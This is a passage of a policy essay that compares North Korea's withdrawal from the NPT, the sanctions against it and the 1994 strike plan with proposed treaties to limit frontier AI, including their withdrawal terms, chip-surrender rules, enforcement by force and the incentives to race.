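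A dispute over access to undeclared sites had also caused the crisis of 1993, and both times North Korea broke off cooperation rather than let inspectors in. But by 2008 it had much more to protect. In 1994 it had agreed to halt a programme that might have produced a bomb or two, in exchange for fuel, reactors and better relations. Now the other five governments were asking it to give up a weapon it had already tested, and were offering much the same things in return.

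### Article X and the day that remained

Article X of the NPT lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all other members and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of those events.

In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate this wording, trace it to the test ban treaty of 1963. American negotiators needed a right to leave to win over the Senate, where some members wanted to be free to resume testing if China began. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any state could abandon a treaty that had come to threaten its supreme interests. When the two powers reused the clause for the NPT, they added the requirements to notify the Security Council and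 state reasons, so that the Council could consider whether a departure threatened peace.

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing an American-South Korean military exercise and the alleged bias of IAEA inspectors. It suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day, arguing that 89 days of notice had already run in 1993 and only one remained.

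Bunn and Timerbaev think that North Korea's reasons did not meet the treaty's test for withdrawal in either year. The exercise was routine, and the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. Even if the inspectors were biased, that would hardly be the kind of extraordinary event the clause describes. Others treated the 2003 announcement as a new notice that took effect three months later, in April. That reading answers the objection that North Korea gave only one day's notice, but not the objection to its reasons.

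The phrase "if it decides" is a difficulty for Bunn and Timerbaev because it seems to let the departing state judge its own case. The United States itself said at the treaty's 2005 review conference that withdrawal was a sovereign right. Bunn and Timerbaev answer that the drafters would not have required a state to give the Council its reasons unless someone was meant to assess them. That is a good argument about what the drafters intended, but the Council never made such an assessment. China and Russia preferred negotiation in 2003, and China would probably have vetoed an order to North Korea. Many treaty members still do not recognise the withdrawal, and if they are right, the whole arsenal violates the NPT. If North Korea did leave, it can be held to account under the treaty only for what it did as a member.

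At the 2005 conference, several governments proposed tightening the clause. The European Union wanted a departing state's civilian nuclear plants and materials to stay under safeguards, and anything it had bought abroad to be frozen and then dismantled or returned. Japan wanted suppliers to have a right to take their equipment back. The United States asked for a prompt Security Council meeting after any notice of withdrawal, and a UN panel of former leaders had already suggested that a notice should trigger an immediate inspection. The conference ended without agreement on any of these proposals. A right to reclaim foreign equipment would have recovered little from Yongbyon, which North Korea had built itself. It would matter much more for AI chips, which nearly every country has to import.

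### Leaving an AI treaty

Article XV of the MIRI draft agreement keeps the NPT's language on extraordinary events and supreme interests but requires 12 months' notice. During that year the departing state must ship its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to approved custody or disable them permanently, under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties, and they cite North Korea as the reason leaving has to be difficult. Under the draft, a state that has left would still face force if it tried to build superintelligence.

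In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, recommends a notice period of only four months for leaving. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale is due to take 12 months. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites.

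The two proposals differ on whom the notice period should protect. Finke wants to protect a member that leaves because an outsider is catching up, since a long wait would hold that member back while the outsider kept building. Scher and colleagues want to protect everyone else from the member that leaves. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause. Fewer states might then sign, though, since the American negotiators of 1963 thought they needed such a clause to get their treaty through the Senate.

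### How much warning a notice period gives

North Korea tested its first bomb 45 months after announcing its withdrawal from the NPT. Even if it had given the full three months' notice required by Article X, that notice would have covered only a fifteenth of the time. The rest of the warning came from the time North Korea still needed for work such as restarting its reactor, separating plutonium and building a device. The 45 months probably overstate the breakout time, because the IAEA's director thought North Korea had the plutonium for several bombs within two years. Even so, other governments had far longer to react than the three months in Article X.

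For AI the notice period would be a much larger share of the total. If a departing state needs a new data centre, and building one takes 4 to 12 months, other governments would have this much time before it is ready:

| What the departing state does | 4 months' notice (Finke) | 12 months' notice (MIRI draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Serves out the notice, then builds | 8 to 16 months | 16 to 24 months |
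| Builds at once and ignores the notice | 4 to 12 months | 4 to 12 months |
| Uses data centres it already has and ignores the notice | None | None |

Training time comes on top, but it may be short. Scher and colleagues put an H100's power draw at 700 watts. If cooling and other equipment double that, a gigawatt site could run about 700,000 of them. At $10^{15}$ operations a second each, they would finish a run of $10^{26}$ operations, a hundred times the draft's legal limit, in

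$$\frac{10^{26}}{7 \times 10^{5} \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 40 hours. Nobody knows how many operations a superintelligence would take, and a developer would need many experiments before a final run. But a state that kept its data centres could be well into forbidden training before other governments had agreed on what to do.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips at the outset, which would lengthen the breakout time because a violator would first have to learn to make them. They chose monitoring instead so that the world could keep using AI. Requiring a country to surrender its chips when it leaves is meant to restore the longer breakout time just as monitoring ends, so Article XV's value depends far more on the surrender than on the 12 months.

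### Would a departing state hand over its chips?

A government that leaves in order to build superintelligence has a strong reason to refuse to give up its chips. North Korea had already expelled the inspectors and kept the fuel rods when it gave one day's notice of its withdrawal. A government with other motives might comply to avoid being attacked, even though its companies and public services use the hardware every day. Other countries would therefore learn a good deal about a government's intentions from a refusal, and earlier than North Korea's neighbours learned of North Korea's, but the chips would still be in the country.

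Shared off-switches would work without the departing state's cooperation. Scher and colleagues mention, as options beyond their draft, switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They also suggest placing important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) discusses North Korea's withdrawal as a test case for enforcement and proposes revoking a violator's compute licences or having its chips deactivate themselves.

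The light-water reactors promised in 1994 would have given outsiders a weaker version of this power, because foreign suppliers could have withheld the fuel. North Korea's enrichment programme might eventually have ended its need for foreign fuel. Similarly, a state that learned to make its own AI chips would escape a licensing scheme. Chips hidden before the scheme began, or sold without the locks, would also escape it.

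Licences would also have to last only hours, or cover a fixed number of operations instead of a period of time. If they lasted a month, a state that left the day after a renewal could use its gigawatt site for another 30 days, long enough for about 18 runs of $10^{26}$ operations.

Even governments that don't plan to cheat may resist such switches, because a rival that could turn off their data centres to enforce a treaty could also do so in a trade dispute or at the start of a war. Finke hopes that governments will build shared controls but assumes for the analysis that they have not. Under that assumption, reputation is the main reason for a great power to stay in the agreement.

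## Sanctions and the threat of force

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after the IAEA referred the case to the Council. In 1993 and 1994 the United States tried to win support for sanctions, but China made clear that it would not support them. Miller and Narang explain that China opposed a North Korean bomb but feared that strong sanctions would bring down the North Korean government. A collapse could send refugees across the Chinese border and, if Korea reunified, bring American troops up to it.

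### Sanctions that came after the bomb

The first nuclear sanctions, in Resolution 1718, covered weapons and luxury goods. Russia and China insisted on weaker rules for inspecting North Korean cargo. After the second test, in 2009, the Security Council widened the arms embargo and tightened financial restrictions. In August and September 2017 it banned exports of coal, iron, lead, seafood and textiles and limited oil imports. By the time the last of these measures passed, North Korea had carried out its sixth and largest test.

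North Korea was hard to sanction. Its leaders had built the economy around self-reliance and would let the population suffer to keep the programme going. It also depended so little on the United States that Washington had almost nothing to cut off. China could have done far more damage, but its trade with North Korea grew dramatically between 2006 and 2014, while UN sanctions were in force. Miller's research suggests that sanctions might have worked if they had been stronger and all the major powers had joined in. The Banco Delta Asia affair gives this some support, because American action over one small bank in Macao hurt North Korea enough to stall the Six-Party Talks.

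The record of sanctions also understates their effectiveness. A government that depends on foreign trade has reason to give up its programme when others merely threaten sanctions, so the Council mostly imposes them on governments that can withstand them.

Some analysts thought punishment would backfire. The Arms Control Association's 1997 article *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* argued that cutting off trade and contact would give North Korea a good reason to acquire nuclear arms. This argument fits the early 1990s, when North Korea accepted limits only in return for substantial benefits. But it fits the period after 2006 less well, since eight years of growing trade with China did not slow the programme either.

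Enforcement has weakened since 2017. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions over North Korean missile tests. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in its war against Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had investigated violations since 2009. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments set up their own monitoring team that October, but it has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. The sanctions are still legally in force in 2026, but their effect depends largely on China and Russia, the two neighbours that have done most to protect North Korea from them.

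North Korea has also found income that doesn't pass through ports or banks. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That is more than 60 times the sum frozen in Macao, though thieves lose part of what they steal when they launder it.

### The plan to strike Yongbyon

The United States came closest to using force in June 1994. The Pentagon had a plan to destroy the Yongbyon plants with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft, and Defense Secretary William Perry believed the strike would not spread radiation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017). The plants were above ground and easy to hit. The strike was meant to keep North Korea from extracting the plutonium in its newly unloaded fuel rods.

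The officials in charge did not expect a strike to end the programme. The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* (2025) reports that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the idea was to hurt the North Koreans enough to bring them back to negotiations. Bombing Yongbyon might not have destroyed the one or two weapons North Korea was thought to have already.

Perry decided against the strike because he expected North Korea to retaliate against South Korea, which would lead to a wider war. Pentagon planners estimated that such a war could cause up to a million military and civilian casualties. The South Korean defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, had told Perry in April that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to a declassified cable published by the National Security Archive (2014).

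South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later claimed to have stopped the attack. According to 38 North's summary of his memoir, he summoned the American ambassador and then appealed to Clinton, arguing that a war would kill countless people and wreck the South Korean economy. He also said he had told Clinton not to expect any South Korean troops (Fox News, *Clinton and Former South Korean President Argued Over Attacking North*). *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994* (Na, 2009) reports a radio interview in which he said the United States would have gone ahead if he had not objected.

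American accounts don't support that last claim. On 16 June Clinton's advisers were still briefing him on the military options when Carter telephoned from Pyongyang with the offer that led to the 1994 freeze. Carter then announced the offer on CNN, which made a strike very hard to order. Kim's story also varied, with one aircraft carrier and seven other warships off the North Korean coast in one version, and two carriers and 33 destroyers in another.

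Kim's opposition to the strike still mattered. Perry and Ashton Carter, who had both worked on the strike plan, wrote in *The Crisis Last Time* (The New York Times, 2003) that American strategy could succeed only with South Korean and Japanese support. In 2008 Kim privately told an American diplomat that he regretted opposing the strike, according to a leaked cable that 38 North cites.

### Israel's wars and South Korea's refusal

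In their June 2026 analysis for 38 North, Tim Park and Uri Kidron generalize from this episode, arguing that a regional rival's willingness to accept the consequences of war decides whether a would-be nuclear state succeeds. They attribute the lack of a bomb in Iraq, Syria and Iran to Israel's willingness, and North Korea's bomb to South Korea's unwillingness. Kim Young-sam's two successors before the 2006 test, Kim Dae-jung and Roh Moo-hyun, also ruled out force.

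Each of the three Israeli cases supports this less well than it seems. Iraq's programme continued after the 1981 bombing and ended only after a large American-led coalition had defeated the country in a war over Kuwait. Israel kept its 2007 strike on Syria covert to avoid retaliation, as Park and Kidron acknowledge, so the case shows little about how much Israel would have endured. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones, and Israel has endured months of economic disruption, but the strikes on Iran may only have delayed its programme.

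South Korea and Israel also faced very different risks. Nearly all of South Korea lies within range of North Korean artillery and short-range missiles. Israel's nuclear rivals were mostly much farther away, and none could threaten it with losses on the scale that Pentagon planners expected in Korea. South Korea's refusal to risk a million casualties doesn't show that it had less resolve than Israel. Park and Kidron recognise the difference in geography but reply that leaders still have a choice, citing Kim's regret as evidence. His regret shows that he came to prefer the other option, but not that a strike would have worked.

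Miller and Narang identify a different limit on force, arguing that North Korea believed the American threats and carried on anyway. Defectors said that Kim Jong Il, who then ran the armed forces, spent much of March 1993 in a bunker. The threat was real. Perry told the makers of PBS Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble*, "We were willing to risk war." Yet North Korea accepted limits only after the United States offered the inducements of the 1994 deal. In 2003, as American troops invaded Iraq, Kim Jong Il again seems to have feared an attack, and he went ahead with the bomb.

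This evidence is about threats, whereas Park and Kidron write about governments that carried them out, so both accounts can be right. The accounts differ more over China. Miller and Narang find it hard to imagine North Korea getting the bomb without Soviet and then Chinese protection, and Narang thinks China's protection also helped deter an American attack. None of the three countries that Israel bombed had a protector as committed. There are only four cases, and they differ in geography, patrons and resolve all at once, so nobody can say how much South Korea's refusal contributed on its own.

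### What bombing Iran achieved

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. According to *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* (Narang and Vaddi, 2025), the strikes substantially damaged Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan and crippled Iran's military leadership. Narang and Vaddi judged that a bomb was probably far out of Iran's reach, although it was unclear how much equipment had survived or how quickly Iran could rebuild. By June 2026 Israel was fighting another campaign against Iran, which suggests that the Israeli government did not consider the matter settled.

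Other governments may also have drawn the wrong lesson from the strikes. For decades Iran had stayed close to a bomb without building one, and it had won relief from sanctions in return for limits on its programme. Narang and Vaddi think a government considering a bomb today will conclude that stopping short is dangerous and that it should follow North Korea's example and build one quickly. If so, using force against one programme could delay it but make the next one harder to stop.

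Timing limits what force can do even when a government is ready to use it. In January 2003 Perry and Carter warned that North Korea could extract plutonium for about five bombs within weeks and then move it anywhere, making it much harder to find and destroy. Narang thinks the possibility that North Korea already had enough plutonium for several weapons helped to deter the United States after it discovered the enrichment programme in 2002.

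The equivalent moment for an AI project comes when training ends. Until then, the work depends on a large data centre that an enemy can find and disable. Afterwards, the developer has a file of weights, which it can copy and send to other sites within hours. An attacker could still limit the model's use by destroying the chips needed to run it at scale, but it could not be sure that it had destroyed every copy. A government that relied on strikes would therefore have to act early, when it had the least evidence of what its rival was building.

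### Force in the MIRI draft agreement

Article XII of the MIRI draft agreement explicitly allows the use of force. It authorises "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence or is about to start. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The article applies equally to members and to states that never joined or have left.

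The draft also tries to limit the damage. A government that acts must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a regime. Other members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, reviews each action afterwards and can penalise one that was unnecessary or excessive.

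Scher and colleagues say that treaties usually leave such threats implicit, and that they spelled theirs out because deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. They cite actions against Iraq and Iran as precedents, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. Elsewhere they cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for punishing a state that has already left a treaty, and concede that the penalties failed to stop North Korea.

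Article XII lets a member act without the Council's prior approval, so neither superpower could use a veto to shield a client, as China shielded North Korea at the UN Security Council. Evidence would be harder to get, because the draft allows surprise inspections of suspected sites only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. Either superpower could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's. Scher and colleagues expect both superpowers to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, which missed some North Korean sites and wrongly suspected others.

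The promise not to retaliate has a similar gap, because it does not bind states outside the agreement, which are the most likely targets. Scher and colleagues base the right to strike on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training an AI model is one. North Korea's neighbours held back in 1994 because they feared its response, regardless of what the law allowed.

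### Who could coerce a superpower?

Sanctions failed to stop North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, from building nuclear weapons, and governments were too afraid to launch strikes. The United States and China, which lead in AI, would be harder to coerce. They have nuclear arsenals and the world's two largest economies, so any coalition that cut off trade with one of them would do itself enormous harm. The plan by Scher and colleagues assumes that both countries want the agreement and will jointly pressure others to comply. They don't claim that outsiders could force either one to do so.

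Combined sanctions could put considerable pressure on most countries that might try to build frontier AI. These countries are far more exposed than North Korea was, because they trade heavily and import their chips. Against a middle-sized economy with no superpower backing it, sanctions might succeed before anyone had to consider force.

The two superpowers could still threaten each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The term echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would perish. In the paper's version, a state that tries to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals have reason to act whether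 they expect the project to succeed or go wrong, since success could leave them at the winner's mercy and a loss of control could endanger everyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. The methods range from covertly degrading a training run to launching missiles at data centres. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments announce in advance how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent to rivals and build them far from cities.

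The 1994 crisis gives reason to doubt threats at the violent end of that range. Perry held back because of the deaths he expected in South Korea after a strike, and moving the target farther from a city would not have prevented them. North Korea had at most a bomb or two then, whereas an American attack on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would risk war between two countries with hundreds or thousands of warheads. Covert sabotage is a more believable threat. Stuxnet destroyed Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, though Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

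A policy of sabotage also requires each side to judge its rival's intentions correctly. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, a nuclear attack, but a bid for AI dominance could look much like ordinary commercial development until late, since both use the same data centres. A mistake like the one American intelligence made about Kumchang-ri could lead one superpower to attack the other over a project that broke no agreement.

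### Whether governments would want to race

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think enforcement would matter less than these difficulties suggest. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a government that understood superintelligence would not want to build it, because doing so would be suicide. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know they would not survive the war.

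North Korea's example only partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. The country refrained from using the bomb, but it was determined to build one, and an AI treaty would have to prevent superintelligence from being built. An unused warhead protects its owner, so a leader who fully understands nuclear war can still want one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need the further claim that nobody can safely possess a superintelligence.

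Governments also have an economic motive to pursue AI that they lacked with nuclear weapons, which protected the Kim family but made North Korea poorer. AI could make its owner rich, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries with more AI chips to outcompete the others economically. Leaders may therefore see racing to build AI as a gamble. Yudkowsky and Soares, who see it as certain death, acknowledge that some state might be reckless enough to race if it believed AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

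How reckless that would be depends on what the leader wants. Suppose a leader values winning at $W$, regards everyone's death as a loss of $D$, counts staying out as zero, and puts the chance of catastrophe at $q$. Racing looks worthwhile when

$$(1-q)W > qD, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{D}{W} < \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

At a 5 per cent risk, the right-hand side is 19, so the leader races unless extinction seems at least 19 times as bad as winning is good. At 25 per cent it is 3. At 95 per cent it is about one-nineteenth, and hardly anyone would race. If the leader expects a rival to build the system anyway, staying out is worth less than zero, which makes racing look better at every level of risk.

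The argument therefore works if leaders come to hold an estimate close to Yudkowsky and Soares's own, which many well-informed people do not share. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, yet his company builds frontier models. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. People who take the danger seriously can still decide to build, at least while they think the odds are in their favour or that someone else will go first.

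Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even a leader who doubted the danger would probably not test the United States, China, Russia and other powers if they all believed their survival was at stake and said clearly that they would use force. North Korea never faced such a coalition, since China would not back even sanctions in 1994. But the United States and China would both have to be convinced of the danger first, and Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither was worried enough to agree to a halt.
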